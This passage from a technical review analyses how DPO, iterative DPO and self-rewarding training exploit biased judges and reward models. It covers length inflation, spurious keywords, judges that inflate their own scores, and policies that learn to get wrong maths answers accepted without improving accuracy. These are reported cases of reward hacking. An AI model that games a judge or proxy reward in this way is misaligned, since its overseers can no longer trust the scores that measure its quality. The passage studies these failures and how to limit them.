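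The measurements do not support the proposed mechanism either. Entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's word choices are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three policies after DPO, and it rose slightly during online training for the strictest one. Sahoo and colleagues try to prove that entropy cannot increase with β, but their derivation ends with the opposite inequality and omits a term for the reference policy's probabilities. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference, so it should usually preserve variety.

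The gap itself raises the most serious doubt. It was negative for most of the training, which by definition means that accuracy did better than the proxy reward relative to their starting values. But Sahoo and colleagues read the negative values as the proxy overestimating quality. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell to −3 million, which suggests that the formula divided by a starting value at or near zero. If the first accuracy test found no correct answers, for example, the formula would divide later accuracy by a tiny constant, and any success would make the gap hugely negative. The cumulative measure would then exclude those periods and, for reasons unrelated to β, the policy with the lowest β would appear to have hacked least.

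All three values of β were also higher than the 0.01 to 0.1 common in DPO experiments, so the experiment compared strict training with very strict training. A better test would include ordinary values, use the same online penalty for every policy, repeat each run several times, and compare unscaled accuracy at equal proxy reward.

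## Does repeating DPO in rounds bring back online exploitation?

Iterative DPO restores most of the online feedback loop by repeating offline training in rounds. In each round, the latest policy generates several answers to every prompt, a judge picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs. If the judge wrongly favours long answers, the first round lengthens the policy's answers, and in the second round the judge chooses among answers that are already long.

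The loop is slower than in fully online training because the judge does not score the changed model's outputs until the round ends. If a flaw first appears halfway through round one, the judge cannot reward it until round two. In Zhang and colleagues' iterative run, the extra bold type likewise appeared only after the first round.

### How drift accumulates

As in Zhang and colleagues' run, most iterative recipes make the latest policy the new reference policy at the start of each round, which resets the penalty on drift. If the judge's rewards $r$ stay the same and each round reaches its optimum, the policy after $K$ rounds is

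$$\pi_K(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(K\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as a single run at β = 0.033. The table applies the formula with β = 0.5 to a feature that starts in 10% of responses and gets an undeserved bonus of 0.5.

| Round | Bias rate | KL divergence from the previous round's policy | KL divergence from the starting policy |
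|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |

Each round looks well regularized, but after three rounds the total KL divergence is more than three times the sum of the divergences within each round. A developer who monitors only the drift within each round will therefore underestimate how far the policy has moved.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy according to the judge's preferences. Then

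$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{k+1}) \;\leq\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_k) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)$$

Each round thus brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$ by at least the distance it moved in that round. This is useful if the judge is right, but a biased judge makes $\pi^*$ biased too, and a higher β only increases the number of rounds needed to approach it.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes updating the reference policy during offline training to reduce overoptimization. The paper acknowledges that this loosens the constraint on drift from the original model, but argues that the loosening is harmless if overoptimization falls. The formula above suggests that whether it is harmless depends on the labels, because a moving reference lets the policy follow them further, whether they are right or wrong.

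*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested updating only the reference policy between rounds while keeping the same preference pairs. The resulting policies won fewer comparisons on unfamiliar prompts than policies that also trained on improved responses. The experiment did not measure how often responses contained a feature that the judge wrongly favoured, so it cannot show whether updating the reference policy or training on new responses spreads a bias.

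Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, attribute a decline in later rounds to the moving reference. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds with 10% of the labels flipped at random. Plain iterative DPO performed best after the second round and got worse in the third. They then made the reference change less abruptly by using a weighted average of the current and earlier policies' parameters. The policy trained with this reference kept improving and won 68.4% of comparisons with the starting policy. Because random flips do not favour any feature, the decline is evidence that repeated rounds can be fragile, but not that the policy exploited a bias.

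### Longer answers in every round

Length provides the clearest evidence of exploitation across rounds. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds against a frozen reward model, Starling-RM-34B. The first round used existing responses from other models. In the later rounds, the latest policy wrote both responses in each pair and served as the reference policy.

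The starting policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,376 characters, and one round of DPO raised this to 2,058. After two more rounds the average was about 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's answers. By then the length-controlled win rate was 12%, far below the raw win rate and below the starting policy's 17.7%. The answers contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning.

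Answers grew by about 700 characters in the first round and by an average of about 1,800 in each of the next two. The change in data after round one may explain part of this acceleration. Another possible reason is that longer answers usually vary more in length. In the earlier formula, length growth is proportional to that variance, so the same preference per token produces larger increases as answers get longer.

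As a remedy, Liu and colleagues applied the length penalty that Park and colleagues had used offline, with α = 0.02, from the second round onwards.

| Policy | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1,376 | 17.7% | 12.4% |
| After round 1, no penalty yet | 2,058 | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| After round 2, with penalty | 1,938 | 42.1% | 41.7% |
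| After round 3, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.5% | 50.3% |

The policy could therefore keep improving its score on this benchmark without writing longer answers. But even with the penalty, its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third.

The 12% figure makes the comparison with plain iterative DPO look clearer than it is. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues give plain iterative DPO a length-controlled win rate of 45.5% and a raw rate of 57.6%, but they don't name the round, so these figures may come from an earlier checkpoint. The iterative policy nearly doubled one-round DPO's raw win rate of 30.4%, but it did worse on two other benchmarks, scoring 18.1 against 22.1 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and 6.41 against 6.50 on MT-Bench. Part of its apparent progress on AlpacaEval probably came from the evaluator's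 bias toward longer responses.

### Why a policy's own responses may favour length

A policy can become wordier when it trains on its own responses, even in a single round. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO in two runs on about 60,000 prompts, using a small model called PairRM to rank the responses in both. The trained policy's answers averaged 1,623 characters when other models had written the training responses and 2,198 when the policy had written them itself. The raw win rate also rose, from 16.4% to 25.2%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%.

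Shen and colleagues then split a fixed total number of pairs into different numbers of rounds. With more, smaller rounds, training was more stable and reached a higher peak, but iterative training also made answers considerably longer.

Their explanation starts with how similar a model's responses are to each other. The winner and loser scored 0.86 on a standard measure of sentence similarity when the policy wrote both, compared with 0.64 for responses from other models. A judge has trouble ranking such similar answers. Shen and colleagues suggest that forcing the policy to separate them produces excessively large updates, which make its answers longer and less informative.

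This hypothesis does not explain why answers get longer and not shorter. A judge that slightly favours length would explain the increase, because a small bias changes more labels when the answers are of similar quality. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 points to the longer answer's score. A shorter answer that is better by 2 points still wins 82% of the time, but one that is better by only 0.2 points wins 43% of the time, so most labels favour the worse answer.

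AIPO, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, changes the quantity inside DPO's log-sigmoid to

$$\beta\big(s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad s = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $s_\theta$ uses the policy's probabilities and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy's. Setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO. With a positive α, training pushes harder on a pair if the reference policy already found the winner more probable than the loser, and less hard if it did not. A second term in the loss raises the winner's probability directly.

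The change also acts as a length penalty. Each extra token lowers a response's log-probability, by about 0.27 on average for Mistral's own answers. If the winner is 100 tokens longer, $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is therefore around −27, and the new term adds 27αβ to the margin. The explicit length penalty adds a similar term.

With the same starting model, prompts and judge, a model trained with AIPO gave answers averaging 2,423 characters and had a length-controlled win rate of 29.6%, while a published model trained with iterative DPO averaged 2,736 characters and had a win rate of 26.4%. When Shen and colleagues ran SimPO in rounds, it produced much longer answers than the other methods, even though it averages log-probabilities over tokens. Dividing by length therefore doesn't reliably prevent overlong answers when the policy repeatedly generates its own training data.

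### How often must the responses be refreshed?

When rounds are very short, iterative training is almost the same as online training. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varying how often they updated the model that writes the responses. They trained one set of policies on mathematics problems with an automatic checker, and another on ordinary user requests with a frozen reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scoring the responses. In the table, mathematics scores come from the first set and chat scores from the second.

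| Training | Writer updated | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | Not reported | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
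| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

On mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating at every step. On chat, intervals of 5 or 10 steps came close to fully online DPO on AlpacaEval, but the 10-step policy was about seven points behind on Arena-Hard. Chat training was too unstable with a 100-step interval, which covered about three passes through the prompts. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less than whether the responses were fresh.

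Answers generally grew longer during training in the online and semi-online chat runs, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's length bias. The reference policy stayed fixed in these runs, so a policy can exploit length even when its reference is never reset. The paper does not compare this growth with offline training at equal KL divergence, so it is unclear how much of it came from fresh responses.

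The mathematics runs had the opposite problem. With a fixed reference policy and faster training, answers could collapse to a few words and accuracy fell. Early in training, the policy's shorter answers were more often correct, so the checker mostly rewarded short answers. Updating the reference along with the policy kept training stable. So a fixed reference limits total drift but is not always safer.

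Training only on chat with online DPO against the reward model also lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, a drop that chat scores do not measure. The paper reports no matching figure for offline DPO, so we cannot attribute the drop to online training in particular.

### Retraining the judge between rounds

The judges in these experiments stayed frozen, so the policy could exploit the same errors in every round. Developers can instead collect new labels on the latest policy's responses and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this with PPO. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human labellers. In each of four rounds, it labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model on the labels, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against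 it.

Overoptimization decreased from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, policies restarted from the initial model still had a positive gold reward at that divergence. Improvements were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained under every variant of the method.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, but by round four the pooled reward model had four times as many labels as one trained only on the latest round. A sample of constant size from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest labels alone, which suggests that the amount of data mattered more than the mix of rounds. Averaging or combining the reward models from different rounds did not clearly help with the smallest reward models, though combining them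 helped more with larger ones.

The starting point of each round also had a large effect. Restarting from the initial policy gave the most robust results. When each round continued from the previous policy, KL divergence accumulated, the policy overoptimized again in round two, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. A better reward model did not repair a policy that had already overoptimized. Starting between the old and new policies gave steady improvement but did not recover the worst runs. These results are relevant to iterative DPO because it normally continues from the latest policy.

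Retraining the reward model can even reinforce its errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, note that the policy's responses determine the reward model's next training set. Standard training ignores this influence, so the policy may fill the dataset with low-quality, high-scoring responses. In their small experiments, quality was most likely to collapse when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. More labels do not solve that problem, because the model cannot fit them all.

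### What retraining can correct

Retraining can remove a reward model's fitting error, but not a preference that the labellers share. Suppose labellers pick the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.5, but the fitted model gives a bonus of 1.5. Once the policy writes many long answers, retraining on new labels for them can correct the bonus to 0.5. If 10% of answers are long at the start and β = 0.5, this correction lowers the optimal policy's share of long answers from 69% to 23%. The share stays above 10% because the remaining bonus reflects the labellers' own preference.

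The experiment by Wolf and colleagues could only show fitting errors being corrected, because the gold model both supplied the labels and measured quality.

An error that the labeller does not share can still survive retraining if the new pairs do not expose it. Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds of their keyword experiment, in which the word "AI" tended to appear in better answers but did not make them better. Each round restarted from the initial policy, with a reward model trained on all the pairs collected so far. New pairs came from the best policy of the previous round, which used "AI" in nearly every response.

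| Round | Only the winner has the keyword | Both have it | Only the loser has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 3.1% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 49.7% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 64.5% | 0.04% |

The keyword spread about as fast in rounds two and three as in round one, then more slowly in round four, and mostly stopped spreading in round five. But the win rate also rose more slowly in round five, so less bias came with a smaller gain in quality.

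The new labels diluted the evidence for the keyword without contradicting it. When only one of two responses contained the word, that response won more than 99% of the time in every round. The number of such wins grew from about 2,100 to 2,600 because the dataset tripled, but the number of pairs in which both responses had the word grew much more. These pairs contain no evidence about the word, but they can teach the reward model about other differences in quality, which may be why it relied less on the keyword. To correct the error directly, the developers would have needed pairs of equally good answers with and without the word, which a policy that always uses the word does not produce.

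When the labeller does share the bias, more data increases the reward model's confidence in it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces such a distortion from the raters' choices to the trained policy, where it shifts the odds of a response exponentially, as any bonus in the reward would. New labels from the same raters contain the same distortion, so retraining doesn't remove the shift. If the reference policy also changes each round, the shift is applied again each time.

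## What happens when a model labels its own training pairs?

In self-labelling, one model writes the responses and also picks the winner of each pair. Most experiments use iterative DPO, with the model replacing an external judge. Updating the policy doesn't change a frozen external judge, so the judge's bias stays constant. In self-labelling, every update also changes the judge, so a preference for long answers can grow stronger in the labels as well as in the responses.

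### Two ways for a model to judge itself

The simplest way to have a model label its own training pairs is to prompt it to score its responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each three times on a five-point scale, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. They used DPO to train the model to prefer the response with the highest average score over the one with the lowest, and the trained model wrote and scored the responses in the next round.

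The other way needs no judging prompt, because DPO training leaves behind an implicit reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, started from models that had already been through DPO. In round $t$ the latest policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the researchers ranked them by

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}$$

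A response's implicit reward is how much the previous round of training raised its probability, and the response with the higher reward is labeled the winner. Implicit rewards often generalize poorly to unfamiliar text, but here they only had to rank the model's own responses. On 500 such pairs, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. Two rounds of training on these labels raised Zephyr-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 20.7%. When the same model was instead prompted to judge the responses, the win rate rose only to 14.1%.

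In theory, ranking by the implicit reward adds no new information about quality. If the previous round reached the optimum for some reward $r$, the log ratio recovers $r$ plus a constant, so the next round repeats the original judge's preferences, including its biases. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) proves that alternating between this labelling and training converges. However, the loss can fall without any answer getting better, because the labels are by definition the ones that best fit the model's current preferences.

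### How a bias can grow in the judge

Take the earlier example of iterative DPO with β = 0.5, in which a feature starts in 10% of responses and gets an undeserved bonus of 0.5 points. Suppose now that after each round, the new judge's bonus is $c$ times the old one. The odds of the feature after $K$ rounds have then grown by a factor of

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\,\big(1 + c + c^2 + \dots + c^{K-1}\big)\Big)$$

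| Round | Bias rate, judge's bonus halves ($c$ = 0.5) | Bonus stays the same ($c$ = 1) | Bonus grows by half ($c$ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 33% | 45% | 58% |
| 3 | 39% | 69% | 93% |
| 4 | 42% | 86% | Over 99% |

The column for $c$ = 1 repeats the earlier result for a frozen external judge. Self-labelling can do worse or better than that, depending on how training changes the judge. Binary labels raise $c$ because they record a slight preference as a certain one. Short training and a poor fit to the labels lower $c$, and with $c$ = 0.5 the bias rate never passes 45%.

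*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) provides the clearest measurements of how a judge changes during training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote responses, judged them, and then, as a "meta-judge", compared pairs of its own judgments to decide which was more accurate. DPO trained it on the preferred judgments as well as the preferred responses. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. When the scores were equal, its preference for whichever judgment came first rose from 48% to 88%.

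The preference for high scores carried over to the judge. After two rounds, the average score it gave to the same set of responses had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Because the responses were fixed, the whole increase came from the judge. A uniform increase would not change the ranking, but when scores cluster near the maximum, good and mediocre answers are harder to separate. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two of four rounds, and report that the meta-judge's position bias hindered further improvement in the third.

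The judge also became more accurate by one measure. Its agreement with GPT-4 on pairs of responses from the original model rose from 51.5% before the first round to 57.4% after the fourth. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that their judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over two rounds of self-labelling. These gains do not rule out growth in bias, because a judge can improve on average while a particular bias gets worse.

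### Longer answers, with and without self-labelling

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the average answer length grew from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552 (the paper gives no unit). The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was not corrected for length, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and found improvement in each round. They acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain.

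A later replication did apply the correction. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds with a prompted self-judge on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but the length-controlled rate peaked at 26.7% after the first round and then slipped back to 24.0%. Most of the apparent progress after round one was therefore extra length. They also compared different sources of labels on the weaker Mistral-7B:

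| Starting model | Source of the labels | Average length in characters, before and after three rounds | Length-controlled win rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Itself, prompted | 1,549 → 2,871 | 23.5% → 24.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Itself, prompted | 965 → 1,192 | 10.7% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Itself, implicit reward | 952 → 1,390 | 10.7% → 14.2% |
| Mistral-7B | External reward model | 945 → 1,291 | 10.2% → 15.9% |

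On Mistral-7B, self-labelling did not consistently lengthen answers more than the external judge did, and the starting model affected length more than the choice of judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* found that after one round, a larger external reward model, Starling-RM-34B, gave a lower length-controlled win rate (24.6%) than self-judging (27.9%). The paper suggests that Starling's length bias may be the reason.

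The implicit reward can strongly favour longer responses. When Chen and colleagues used it without correction, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. They then subtracted a penalty of α per character from the reward before picking the pairs, and searched for the α that brought the average gap closest to zero. With α = 0.023, winners were on average 21 characters shorter than losers. This search needs no extra training runs, whereas tuning a length penalty in one-shot DPO does.

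| Share of original preference data in the mix | Length penalty | Average answer length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2,570 | 13.3% |
| None | α = 0.023 | 2,109 | 18.9% |
| None | α = 0.046 | 876 | 14.4% |
| Half | None | 2,600 | 15.9% |
| Half | α = 0.023 | 1,848 | 19.0% |
| Half | α = 0.046 | 1,185 | 14.9% |

Replacing half of the self-labelled pairs with the original preference data raised quality a little, but shortened answers only when the penalty was also in place. A balanced dataset can still be biased. If better answers to these prompts need more words, forcing the length gap to zero removes a legitimate preference.

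*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* controls length by choosing the shortest response near the top score as the winner and the longest near the bottom as the loser. In the fourth round, answers averaged 2,003 characters with this rule and 2,212 without it. The final length-controlled win rate was 39.4%, compared with 22.9% for the original model and 35.5% for self-rewarding with length control but no meta-judge.

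### Do agreeing judges make safer labels?

A model that labels its own training pairs has no outside check on those labels, but its different ways of scoring a pair can be compared. Zhou and colleagues found that the prompted judge and the implicit reward of the same model disagreed on about 50% of pairs. If two judges are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and make independent errors, they disagree on a share $a(1-b) + b(1-a)$ of pairs. That share is one half only if at least one judge is 50% accurate, which is no better than chance. On a benchmark of labelled pairs, Mistral-7B's prompted judge was indeed about 50% accurate.

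Their remedy, SCIR, trains the two judges to agree and runs DPO only on pairs where they do. After three rounds, Mistral-7B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 35.0% with answers of 2,161 characters, against 24.0% and 2,871 characters for plain self-rewarding. SCIR also included a length penalty, which the plain version lacked, so agreement does not account for the whole difference. In a separate third-round test with Mistral-7B, removing agreement training lowered the win rate from 24.9% to 22.7%, and removing pair selection lowered it to 22.4%. Answer length hardly changed in either case.

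On that model, SCIR's answers doubled from 953 to 1,941 characters, a larger increase than under any other source of labels. This is unsurprising, because keeping only the pairs on which judges agree filters out random errors but keeps shared ones. Suppose each judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time, independently of the other. They agree on 53% of such pairs, and in those the longer answer wins 73% of the time, so filtering strengthens the bias in the remaining labels. Filtering also helps by discarding a larger share of close calls than of clear ones, since two judges who each recognize a clearly better answer 90% of the time agree on 82% of those pairs.

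*CREAM* compares rounds instead of judges. The current model and its predecessor both rank the responses, and the share $C$ of rankings on which they agree sets the confidence of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)$$

With $C$ = 0.8, the loss is smallest when the policy gives the winner an 80% chance of being preferred, whereas ordinary DPO keeps pushing towards 100%. Wang and colleagues report that *CREAM* made the rewards more consistent and improved performance. It should slow the exaggeration of weak preferences, which can push $c$ above 1. But if a model ranks long answers higher in both the last round and this one, its rankings agree, and *CREAM* treats the preference as reliable.

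Consistency works best as a training signal when a bias makes a judge contradict itself. *ConsistRM* (2026) used this signal to train a judge whose verdicts had changed when the two responses swapped places. The judge's score for correct and consistent verdicts rose by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. Swapping reveals a preference for the first position but not for length, because the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

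### A taste for its own wording

Language models often rate their own text more highly than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the effect. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) links self-preference to low perplexity, meaning that the text is easy for the judge to predict. Generators learn to write such text, so the survey describes the bias as especially hard to remove from self-improvement loops.

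Researchers disagree about the size of judges' self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four earlier studies and replaced the judge's own answers with wrong answers from other models. On average, the judges' uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

In self-labelling, the same model writes both responses, so the judge can't favor one for being its own, but it can favor the more predictable one. Suppose a model uses two equally good phrasings 60% and 40% of the time. As a judge, it adds 0.2 times the log-probability of the phrasing to its score, and β is 0.1. After one round at the optimum, the more common phrasing's share rises to 77%. After a second round, it reaches 88% if the original model is still the judge, but 97% if the updated model is, because the first round also strengthened the model's preference for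 that phrasing as a judge.

Self-labelling can also teach a model to win a judge's approval without becoming more accurate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K mathematics problems. The answer format suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When the reward instead depended on an exact match with the known answer, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three points.

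Much of this failure occurred even when the judge stayed fixed. On a smaller sample, the frozen original judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. Requiring judges from three model families to agree did not solve the problem, since they unanimously accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before, so length bias was not the cause.

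The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. It was only about nine points when the model reasoned in writing and was right 84% of the time. Zhou also made the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 1%. This method suits problems with one checkable answer but helps little in choosing between a plain essay and a padded one.

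### Self-judging in online reinforcement learning

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rounds with GRPO, so the judge evaluated every new response from the policy. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and the task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Under three of the four judging prompts tested, the policy found ways to get wrong answers accepted, and its rising reward no longer reflected its true performance. Under the most explicit prompt, training worked about as well as with an automatic checker, and the policy improved by roughly 20% over the starting model.

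Results on integration problems were better. With the same small model as judge, accuracy on an exam for university students rose 8% from the starting model to 43%, then levelled off. With GPT-4o as judge, a different policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek, improved from 50% to 67%. Simonds and colleagues found GPT-4o less sensitive to prompt wording and harder to exploit, although it scored only 42% on the exam.

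That comparison changes both the judge and the policy, and the GPT-4o run was not self-judging. The worst exploitation of the small judge happened on Countdown, not on integration. The experiment is still good evidence that a small judge can fail or succeed depending on its instructions. It cannot show what happens when the judge is updated during online training, because both judges stayed fixed.

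### Does repetition alone amplify a trait?

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a model's habits grow stronger when it trains on its own output. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then trained each generation on text from the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplifying if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score rose at least 15 points above the first model's.

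With supervised fine-tuning, the trait usually stayed level or faded. In the version that used free-form documents, it amplified in 12 of 270 runs. In the chat version, the researchers repeated configurations that had amplified the trait, starting from a newly trained first model, and only 1 of 170 runs amplified it again. Amplification also tended to ruin the text, and one model whose trait amplified ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

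DPO gave a different result when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model. Superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful advice barely grew. Most of these models remained coherent, though their sentences became very short in some runs. When every cycle restarted from the initial model, the amplification mostly disappeared.

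In these experiments, the winning response always came from the model's predecessor and the losing one usually came from the initial model, to imitate users who prefer whatever is newest. No judge compared the responses, and the pairing rule ensured that every pair favoured the trait. In self-rewarding training, both responses come from the same model, and the judge determines whether a pair favours the trait. Roe and colleagues also left sycophancy, the trait most like a known judge bias, out of the DPO runs.

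The way the pairs were built also bears on why restarting worked. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward for such pairs is the log ratio of the predecessor's to the initial model's probability. If $\pi_0$ is the initial model, the optimal policy in cycle $j$ is

$$\pi_j \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the predecessor has twice the initial model's odds of showing the trait, and β is 0.4, the highest value in the experiments. In theory, the trait would grow either way: a restarted model, with the initial model as its reference, would end up with 5.7 times the initial odds, and a continued one with 11.3 times. The trait did not grow in the main restarted runs, probably because each cycle made a single pass over at most 160 pairs, too few to approach the optimum. With 600 pairs and a constant learning rate, it rose slightly, then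 stopped rising after the second cycle.

Restarting protects less against judge bias when the latest model labels the pairs than when a judge with a fixed bonus does, because the model's bonus can keep growing even though the policy starts afresh. In the earlier example with a fixed bonus and $c$ = 1, restarting both the policy and its reference would hold the optimal bias rate at 23% in every round, instead of letting it reach 86% by the fourth.

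## What does each regime require of its judge?

An offline judge has to be accurate only on a finite set of pairs, which a developer can inspect before training. An online judge also has to be accurate on responses that the model learned to produce from the judge's earlier scores. A judge that is good enough for offline training can therefore be unsafe for online training.

### What offline labels need

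An offline judge must label its pairs accurately, but the direction of its errors matters as well as their number. Suppose a judge mislabels 500 of 10,000 pairs. If 250 of the errors favour the longer answer and 250 favour the shorter one, the policy learns nothing about length from them. If all 500 favour the longer answer, the policy learns to pad its answers. Even correct labels can mislead if the good answers in a dataset happen to share an irrelevant feature, such as the keyword "AI" in the experiments of Hahm and colleagues. Labels should therefore not correlate, within the dataset, with features that do not affect quality.

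A developer can look for such a correlation in pairs where the feature accompanies the worse answer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 judges on pairs of this kind. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. The judge with the best overall score picked the correct answer in 89.0% of pairs when that answer had the richer style, 74.7% when both had the same style, and 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing, when the incorrect answer had the richer style.

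A judge's accuracy thus depends on the mix of pairs. If style favoured the correct answer in nine pairs out of ten and the incorrect answer in the tenth, this judge would get about 85% right. With an even split, it would get 68%.

Once the developer knows where the labels are wrong, they can relabel or remove doubtful pairs. The judge can be slow and expensive, such as a panel of experts, because it labels each pair only once. Even good labels do not guarantee a good policy, because the DPO loss does not constrain responses outside the dataset.

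### What online scores need

An online judge must rank the policy's responses correctly and quickly at every stage of training. Each run in Lyu and colleagues' mathematics experiments needed 76,800 verdicts, which would take a person 1,280 hours at one minute per verdict.

Labelling an offline dataset can take even more verdicts. For *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, judges scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, or 300,000 responses in all. But a developer can reuse these labels when trying a new β or learning rate, while every online run needs new ones. Lyu and colleagues needed almost 2.8 million labels for their 36 main runs. The need for so many labels favours small judges, but Gao and colleagues found that true quality declined sooner when the reward model was smaller.

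The size of the gaps between scores also matters online. Suppose a policy gives a better and a worse answer equally often, and the judge scores them 0.52 and 0.50. Offline, these scores produce a good label, because DPO uses only which answer won. Online, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{0.02/\beta}$. At β = 0.1, this raises its share only from 50% to 55%, whereas a one-point gap would raise it above 99.9%. Small gaps also produce small updates, unless the algorithm rescales the scores, as some versions of GRPO do.

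Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two random responses from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

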